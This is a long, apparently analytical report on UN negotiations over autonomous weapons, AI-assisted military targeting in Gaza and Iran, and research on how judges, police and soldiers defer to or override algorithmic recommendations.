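In August the ICRC proposed a paragraph that would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention defines mines in much the same terms. The proposed ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. An inspector could check compliance by looking at the target profile, without judging how well the weapon distinguishes fighters from civilians.

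The ICRC argues that these weapons would endanger wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also expects them to spread. Armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them, and police forces might use them. Even a state that trusted its own army to use anti-personnel weapons carefully would have to address the risk of spread, because it could not control who copied them.

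For autonomous weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military objectives by nature. This would reduce the risk of a weapon striking something that had returned to civilian use after the user chose it as a target, such as a bus that had been carrying soldiers. It would not protect a family living beside a military radar, so the attacker would still have to assess the expected civilian harm.

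Human Rights Watch also wants references to human rights law and a ban on weapons that target people, but told delegates in September that these could wait for the negotiations. Its immediate demand was a mandate to negotiate. On 25 August, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General had jointly appealed for the same mandate, the ICRC reported.

### The November 2026 mandate

The CCW's parties held their Seventh Review Conference, a general meeting on the convention's operation and future, from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries had already proposed 25 days of negotiations on a binding protocol, with a draft in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, had suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold.

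The conference adopted neither. Under the new mandate, the expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. JURIST attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

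A bloc of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots listed 98 states as supporting or open to binding negotiations. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. The two counts may not measure the same thing, so the difference does not prove that 22 governments changed their positions. Decisions required consensus, so even broad support was not enough to open negotiations.

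The Swiss government and the Swiss president of the conference called the mandate a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted. Both judgements have some basis. The group's previous task was to formulate elements, and it must now write an instrument. But a government that opposes a treaty can take part in the drafting for two years and then refuse to make the result binding.

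Leaving the legal form open may also affect the text. A delegation that would easily accept a strict rule in a voluntary instrument will resist the same rule if it fears the instrument will be a treaty. The chair is therefore likely to have trouble with "shall" and "should" again.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, as governments did for the 1997 mine ban and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either of those treaties. Russia has called discussing autonomous weapons outside the CCW counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW, saying that competing forums could deepen divisions between states.

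### What an inspector could check

The CCW has no inspectorate, and the September report is not binding. But a national auditor, or an official under some future treaty, could try to use the report's text to inspect a weapon such as the munition that searches for air-defence radars.

The inspector can fairly easily establish whether paragraph 25 covers the munition, because test reports will show whether the munition can find and attack a radar by itself and whether such an attack can kill the crew. A network of sensors and weapons would be harder to assess, for the reasons Sari gives.

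The inspector could also ask for the legal review and compare its date with the date the weapon entered service. The text would help less if engineers had since changed the targeting software. The American delegate said in September that the group needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modified systems. An army might therefore have a valid review of software it no longer uses.

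The report requires that people *can* understand the use and anticipated effects of an autonomous weapon in different circumstances. On 3 September the chair said he had chosen this wording because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. An inspector can check that a manual exists and covers the likely failures, and that the army offers training. The requirement might still be met if the commander who launched the weapon had never opened the manual.

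The requirement for control and human judgement would be the hardest to inspect. Even the fuller draft that the ICRC defended in the last week set no maximum search area or duration. One army might let the munition search ten square kilometres for 20 minutes, while another might let it search a whole province for a day, and both could say that a person had judged the limits suitable. An inspector could check whether each army had obeyed its own limits, but could not use the text to show that those limits were too wide.

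The December draft would have given the inspector more to check. With a defined perimeter, anyone with the strike coordinates could have checked whether the munition stayed inside it. With targets restricted to military objects, the inspector could have compared the intended kind of target with what the munition hit. The reliability requirement in the July draft would have made test failures relevant, though it set no acceptable failure rate. Each of these rules concerned a fact that someone other than the commander could examine, though none would have shown whether the commander thought carefully.

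Each government also controls access to the evidence. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The United States and India suggested that states exchange information about their practice, and the American proposal was explicitly voluntary. Such an exchange could reveal how armies limit their autonomous weapons, but each army would choose which examples to present.

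## When a person approves targets that software has selected

The UN text of September 2026 describes weapons that can find and attack a target without an operator's intervention. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have instead used decision-support systems. Both militaries say that people make the decisions, but in both cases insiders have described staff who relied too heavily on the software.

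### From data to strike

The systems differ in detail, but a target usually passes through five steps.

1. The software collects data, such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and older intelligence records. The main American platform is the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*
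2. The software looks for a score or a match. It may rate how closely a person's behaviour resembles that of known fighters, recognise a missile launcher in an image, or find an address in a military database.
3. It nominates everything above a threshold as a possible target. Maven also matches targets with munitions, according to Defense One (2026).
4. A person approves or rejects each nomination.
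5. A crew attacks the location it receives, and software may then help to assess the damage.

People influence the result well before the fourth step. Someone decides whom the software should treat as a known fighter, how old the data may be and where to set the threshold. If an army lowers the threshold from 80 to 70 on a scale of 100, its target list grows even though nobody has learned anything new about the people on it. The approving officer may not know that the threshold has changed.

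### Lavender in Gaza

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Abraham's sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

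According to these officers, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had identified Hamas members correctly in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, officers only had to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

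Checking that a target was male could not protect civilian men. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. An officer who listened to a call only to find out whether the speaker was male would have approved the son as a target.

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home. Two of the officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant during the first weeks.

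The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. A longer IDF explanation (2024), last updated in October 2026, adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's target before an operational commander decides whether to strike. Each strike also requires its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. Under these rules, neither Lavender nor Habsora, a related tool that suggests buildings and other objects, may be the sole basis for a target.

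Much of the IDF's answer concerns what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if staff ignored the procedures or commanders suspended them. The Amsterdam appeal court faced the same problem with Uber's review team and wanted evidence of what the team did in practice. No outsider has comparable evidence about Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

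The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This part of the denial is harder to accept, because Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military data science centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The army ranked the results and chose a threshold. The lecturer was talking about an operation in 2021 and may have meant a different tool. He also said that people made the final decisions.

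### What 206 hours can show

Approving 37,000 targets at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. The table shows how long more careful reviews of the same list would take if 20 officers each worked eight hours a day.

| Time per target | Total time | Days for 20 officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1.3 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 19 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 231 |

Even an hour might be too little time to decide whether someone belongs to an armed group. An army that wants tens of thousands of targets within weeks therefore needs far more reviewers or must accept very brief reviews.

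The total does not measure what the IDF did, because B. described his own habit at one stage of the process, and 37,000 was the largest number of people marked, not the number whom officers approved or aircraft attacked. An analyst might have studied some of the names for hours beforehand, and B. said that an examination of likely civilian harm followed his approval.

If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of those marked were not Hamas members. A random sample of 300 is normally large enough to give a result within three or four percentage points of the true rate, but B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. A lower threshold would probably bring in more people who had no role in the fighting, and the error rate from the earlier sample would not reflect that.

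A 10% error rate is an average across all the men the software marked. A man who scored 99 was presumably less likely to be a civilian than one who barely passed. Neither the error rate nor a score can establish whether a particular man was a fighter, or what an officer knew about him.

The alleged rule about checking only the target's sex is better evidence about individual decisions. If officers followed it, nobody at that stage checked whether the man was a fighter, however long the check took. The rule on precautions in attack requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and officers who had time to listen to a voice might also have had time to confirm whose it was. One of Abraham's sources defended the practice by saying that mistakes were statistically acceptable. That is not a legal defence, because an attacker must verify each target and not just the average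 quality of a list.

### The strikes on Iran

American officials have confirmed using AI in the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or days into seconds. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported.

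A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have had longer for each target, because several teams can work at once and planners can approve targets before a war starts.

On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Reported deaths range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility or published its investigation, but Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

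The evidence that the school was misidentified because of old data is strong, although it comes from unnamed officials. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Satellite images showed that the building was fenced off from a neighbouring base between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports.

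The software's part in the mistake is less certain. According to the same summary, investigators blamed excessive reliance on AI, among other failures, and some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon says that Maven does not select targets. Sources cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was not an official finding.

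Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic model connected to Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic, who may have wanted to protect the company, told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. No published record settles the dispute.

More time would not necessarily have saved the school, because a reviewer who saw only the old label and an old image could have studied them for hours and found nothing wrong. The reported problem at Minab was mainly outdated information, whereas the officers Abraham interviewed described a procedure that gave them no opportunity to use information. An official can therefore approve a target in good faith with no real chance of noticing that it is a school.

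### Ukraine

There is less public evidence about how officers in Ukraine review software's recommendations. In February 2023 Palantir's chief executive told Reuters that the company was responsible for most of the targeting there, but this is a supplier's claim about its own product. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that its Avengers system, which analyses drone and camera footage, detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That figure does not show how many detections officers approved as targets or how many led to a strike.

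On some Ukrainian drones, a pilot chooses the target on a screen and software steers the last few hundred metres, so that jamming cannot interrupt the attack. Ukrainian drone makers have discussed the limits of automatic targeting and the case for leaving the final step to a person, according to Air Force Times. Lavender and Maven raise a different problem, because the software proposes the target and the person might do no more than confirm it.

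### How an approval changes the rules

Paragraph 25 of the UN expert group's report covers only weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention, so it excludes a system that needs an officer's approval before every attack. It does not specify how much the officer must know before approving an attack, or whether pressing a button after 20 seconds counts as intervention.

A government could use this gap by adding a screen on which an operator must approve each target to a drone that can find and attack vehicles by itself. If the drone physically cannot fire without that approval, paragraph 25 probably no longer covers it, even if the operator approves every target. If a commander can switch the approval step off, the paragraph should still cover the drone, because its description depends on what a system is capable of doing.

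The text fits Lavender less well than it fits that drone, because a pilot flew to the house and released the bomb, so a human plainly intervened in the engagement. But the pilot would not normally know why the army believed a militant lived there. Someone who had no part in selecting the target might therefore satisfy even a strict reading of "intervention".

The ordinary law of war still applies to both systems. A commander who approves a target must take the same precautions whether the name came from software or from an informant. Adding an approval button exempts a system only from the special limits that states may set for autonomous weapons. If the instrument states are to draft in 2027 and 2028 keeps the same description of those weapons, an army could escape the limits by adding an approval step, even if that step changes nothing.

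### Could the SCHUFA reasoning apply in war?

Under the SCHUFA ruling on EU data protection law, a score can itself be the decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. By analogy, if officers nearly always adopted Lavender's output, that output would be the decision to target a man, even if they approved the target afterwards.

The analogy fits the officers' account well, because they said the army asked them to treat Lavender's result almost as an order. That is stronger reliance than the Court described in SCHUFA. The analogy fits Minab less clearly, because nobody has published how often American reviewers rejected Maven's recommendations.

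SCHUFA would be hard to use in a court case about targeting because it interprets the word "decision" in the GDPR, which does not govern the choice of military targets. More importantly, the GDPR prohibits most solely automated decisions, so classifying a score as such a decision can make it unlawful. The law of war contains no such prohibition. A judge who found that Lavender had made the decision would still have to determine whether the attack was indiscriminate, disproportionate or careless.

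The Court of Justice also wanted the person scored to be able to obtain an explanation. A person on a target list has no comparable right, and an army would argue that giving him one would defeat the purpose of the attack. The ruling also depended on a finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. Banks can give a court the records needed to show this, but armies treat their records as secret.

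SCHUFA would not support a commander's argument that the software, or whoever built it, was responsible instead. The Court added a duty for the credit agency without deciding that the bank had none.

The law of armed conflict may independently support part of the reasoning in SCHUFA. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I imposes its main precautionary duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. An officer who sets a threshold, or orders staff to adopt a list unchecked, could reasonably count as someone who plans the attacks that follow. Israel is not a party to the protocol, but similar duties bind it under customary law. This approach places responsibility on people earlier in the process, roughly as SCHUFA did with the credit agency. It would be hard to apply to an engineer who built a general-purpose tool years before and knew nothing of any particular operation.

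States could close the gap more directly by agreeing that an approval counts as human intervention only if the person has assessed the target and can reject it. The United Kingdom's data protection statute already uses a similar idea, "meaningful human involvement". Governments that use these systems would have good reason to resist, since the rule would lead to questions about how their officers spend those 20 seconds. Any one of them could block the rule, because adopting it requires consensus.

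### The case for targeting software

Human targeting was not reliable before these tools existed. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Software can search all of it. The IDF told the Washington Post (in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald) that its tools had reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

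His argument has some force, because grief and anger affect judgement. But people under the same pressures chose Lavender's threshold. B. also said that commanders shouted for more targets, and that the army lowered the threshold when it had too few targets.

A better argument for the software is that it can compare thousands of proposed targets in seconds with an army's no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. In the Minab case, it could also have found the analyst's 2019 note if the databases had been connected. After the strike, Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so that it could flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building was in civilian use, according to The Yeshiva World. A warning that a proposed target has a sports field would give an officer something specific to check.

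Checking targets against a no-strike list is only as reliable as the list. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a school missing from them will produce no warning. Lawfare argues that failing to keep no-strike lists up to date could itself violate the law of war. People also have to investigate the warnings, but Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

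An army can use the time it saves to spend longer on each doubtful target or to approve more targets in the same time. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armies mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, which leaves reviewers very little time. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

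There is little evidence on the results of AI targeting. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with it in Somalia. He found that civilian harm had increased and saw no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This counts against a general claim that AI makes targeting safer, but it does not prove that AI made targeting worse, because the increase could have other causes, such as a change in the number of strikes or in the rules for approving them.

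Better records may be the most useful benefit for a court. Software can log which data supported a nomination, which version of the model produced it, who opened the file and how long they looked. After an ordinary air strike, investigators often have to rely on memory. But a senior official had publicly credited AI with helping to find targets for strikes on Iraq in February 2024, and Central Command still said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. A log can expose an approval given without real review only if the military keeps the log and lets someone outside the chain of command read it.

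## How people behave when they review a machine's recommendation

An Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by the Lavender system said he added nothing as a human. Researchers have studied other reviewers, mostly judges, more closely. Many of them instead ignore the recommendation, or follow it for some defendants and not for others.

Two rates help in comparing the studies. The override rate is the share of all machine recommendations that the reviewer changes. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. Researchers can often work out the override rate from court files, but the catch rate is much harder to measure because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

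### Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia uses a risk worksheet to steer low-scoring nonviolent offenders away from prison. It led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, according to the abstract in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). The state introduced the worksheet to reduce its prison population, but *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) detected no fall in incarceration or gain in public safety.

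In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI advice to judges, including how judges in Virginia used their discretion to depart from a sentencing tool's advice. Age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. The tool's influence also shrank over time.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumes that people whom judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as people with the same score whom they released. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning them, the simulation may underestimate reoffending.

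A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drugs, fraud and larceny found markedly less jail time for low-risk offenders, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. It also found signs of continuing bias against Black offenders. Both studies could be right about jail time, since judges can give low-risk offenders less of it and offset the reduction with harsher sentences for others.

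The effect of a recommendation is easier to isolate in Kentucky, because judges there could see risk scores before anyone told them how to use them. The score ran from 0 to 24, and 14 or more counted as high risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not set cash bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, for anyone with a low or moderate score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases just below the high-risk threshold with cases just above it, before and after the change.

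Lenient decisions rose by around 40% in cases that scored just below the cutoff. The law had also required judges to consider the score, which some may have ignored before. After accounting for those judges, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40%.

Albright found that judges departed from the tool's recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The Intercept (2020) reports that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Two people with the same score may face different charges, so this gap does not by itself prove prejudice. Still, giving two defendants the same recommendation cannot ensure equal treatment if judges can follow it for only one of them.

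Kentucky law required judges to give a reason when they rejected a machine's recommendation, according to the Kentucky Law Journal's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*. This seems to have restrained judges only for a while, since more than half of the law's initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. The Intercept found no oversight of how judges used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them.

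### Two randomised trials

A study of a new law has to separate the law's effect from everything else that changed at the time. A randomised trial avoids this problem by showing judges the defendant's score in some cases and hiding it in others. Researchers have run two such trials with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring system based on age and criminal history. A local formula turns its scores into a recommendation on bail.

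The first trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019 (*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, 2025). The judge held a hearing, read a police affidavit about the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the arrested person's job and family (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

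*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided without a hearing. They logged into an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal history they chose to look up.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Judge and tool disagreed, score hidden | 30.1% | 57.7% |
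| Judge and tool disagreed, score shown | 24.5% | 51.7% |
| Usual disagreement | The tool was harsher | The judge was harsher |

Showing judges the score had a small effect, reducing disagreement by about six percentage points in both places. Agreement is poor evidence of influence. In Dane County, judges who saw the score agreed with it in about 75% of cases, but most of that agreement would have occurred anyway, since judges who had not seen the score made the same decision as the tool in about 70% of cases.

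When the tool recommended release and the Utah judges could see the recommendation, they still set cash bail about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% when they could not see it. The judges had little to read besides the score and used a quick online procedure, but these conditions are evidently not enough to make a reviewer defer.

In Dane County, seeing the score did not make judges' decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if, for example, the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble without it. They could compare average error rates with and without the score because access to it was randomized. They also estimated that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by imposing unnecessary bail.

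Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary of the study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have alone. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them.

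A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that review is good. The Dane County judges added something the tool lacked, but most judges in the other study made the recommendations they reviewed worse.

### Police and prison staff in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level. The woman's protection depends on that level, ranging from occasional, discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

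In Spain, police use the VioGén algorithm to assess the risk of gender violence. Officers may raise the risk level it assigns if they see a greater danger, but they seldom do. Officials said that police accept the score about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by a Spanish organisation, also gives this figure and concludes that the decision was in effect being left to the algorithm. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had only limited data.

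The conclusion may be right, but a 95% agreement rate does not establish it. No group of officers made the assessment without seeing the score, so nobody knows how often they would have chosen the same level on their own. The calculation also uses the officer's own answers, which should produce some agreement even if the officer thinks carefully.

A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed found that the system had rated the risk as negligible or low in 55 cases. These figures don't show how often officers catch ratings that are too low, because they leave out women who survived after an officer raised the level. In the ministry's broader figures, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm.

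Catalan prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend after release. Prison and justice staff make the final assessment and may disagree with the tool's result. They seem to agree with it in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

Spanish police and prison staff thus appear to defer to a tool's recommendations much more than American judges do. One plausible reason is that judges are independent, whereas police officers work in a hierarchy that has adopted the tool, and their superiors can ask why they departed from it.

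### Military experiments and air-defence accidents

Armies rarely publish how often officers reject a recommendation, so the best numbers come from experiments. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy.

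After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers presented as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their first answer, and they changed it 23% of the time.

How likely people were to change their answer after AI advice varied with their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and practical experience into one index, and estimated the probability at 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They think people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate how well they understand it. The estimates include people who switched to a correct answer, so they show who is easiest to influence, not who makes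 the most mistakes.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9%.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following its advice and civilians an 18.2% chance, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets had also done much better in practice, with 77% correct against the civilians' 52%, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

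Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that distrust of the algorithm was the more common problem. The 45% figure may be too high, because it may count people as refusing advice when they kept a first answer that already matched it. The cadets' 516 trials are almost exactly the number expected if every easy round with AI advice was counted.

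The cadets volunteered for a short online exercise in which nobody could die, so their results are weak evidence of how a tired crew under attack would behave. Past accidents give some idea of what can go wrong in combat. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established organisational practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings, which encouraged crews to defer to it.

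A crew can also wrongly reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### Judges who use language models

Judges now use language models in addition to risk scores. These models can recommend a decision and also draft the reasons for it. In a late 2025 survey of US federal judges, more than 60% of respondents had used generative AI in their judicial work, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Fewer than a quarter used it every week. Only 112 of the 502 judges surveyed replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

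In the largest experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The third took only the general course.

Mehmood and colleagues had access to the judges' prompts, nearly 60% of which asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked for more substantial work, such as assessing the right decision, producing the reasoning, or writing an order with little guidance. These last prompts come close to what Colombia's Constitutional Court has forbidden.

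Training in how to use the assistant led judges to ask it more often to improve or summarise text, and less often to answer open legal questions, where a model is more likely to invent something and the judge has more to check. Courts with a typical share of trained judges resolved about 6% more cases, and appeals did not become more common.

The results are encouraging, but they do not show how often judges catch wrong answers, because the researchers did not plant any to test this. An appeal rate is also an indirect measure of quality, since many people with good grounds for appeal may never file one.

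### Why some reviewers defer and others override

Time pressure and difficulty increase deference. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft or allowed less time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite psychological research linking automation bias to workload. But the Utah judges rejected most release recommendations despite a quick procedure and little information, so workload cannot fully explain how much people defer.

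Blame probably matters as much. Albright compared two explanations for the change in Kentucky. Judges might have treated the recommendation as new information about the defendant, or they might have expected less blame for a bad outcome if they followed it. She looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. These defendants were obviously low-risk, so the recommendation gave judges no new information, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, which supports the blame explanation.

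The same incentive could explain why Spanish police rarely change a VioGén score. An officer who accepts a low score can blame the system if the woman comes to harm, whereas raising the score commits the force to more protection, which the officer may have to justify. No experiment has tested this explanation on the Spanish police, but it would account for low override rates even among officers who do not particularly trust the software.

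Fear of blame can also make a judge reject a lenient recommendation. A released defendant who commits a violent crime may end up in the news, but nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. This fear may have been one reason for the harshness in Utah. It does not fit the behavior of the judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, who overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release. Those judges may have been willing to accept more risk than the algorithm's designers were.

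Experienced judges can weigh a tool's bail recommendation against their own views and facts the tool leaves out, but they do not all use those facts well. Among the 62 judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, those who beat the algorithm were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that those who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of misconduct.

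A tool's reliability can make reviewers careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen a system get hundreds of cases right has little reason to study the next one closely. The system's few errors may then be harder to catch than those of a less accurate system.

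The timing of a recommendation also affects how people review it. In two experiments with simulated criminal cases, volunteers judged whether defendants were guilty and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own view. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, and reduced it more when they saw the advice first. Most judges with a pre-sentence report also see the risk score first, because it is in the file they read before forming a view.

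### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies ask, because they cannot reliably tell good recommendations from bad ones and their overrides often add new errors or biases.

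Green thinks this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. A government can adopt a flawed or controversial tool and reassure the public that a human will catch its mistakes. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to prevent it.

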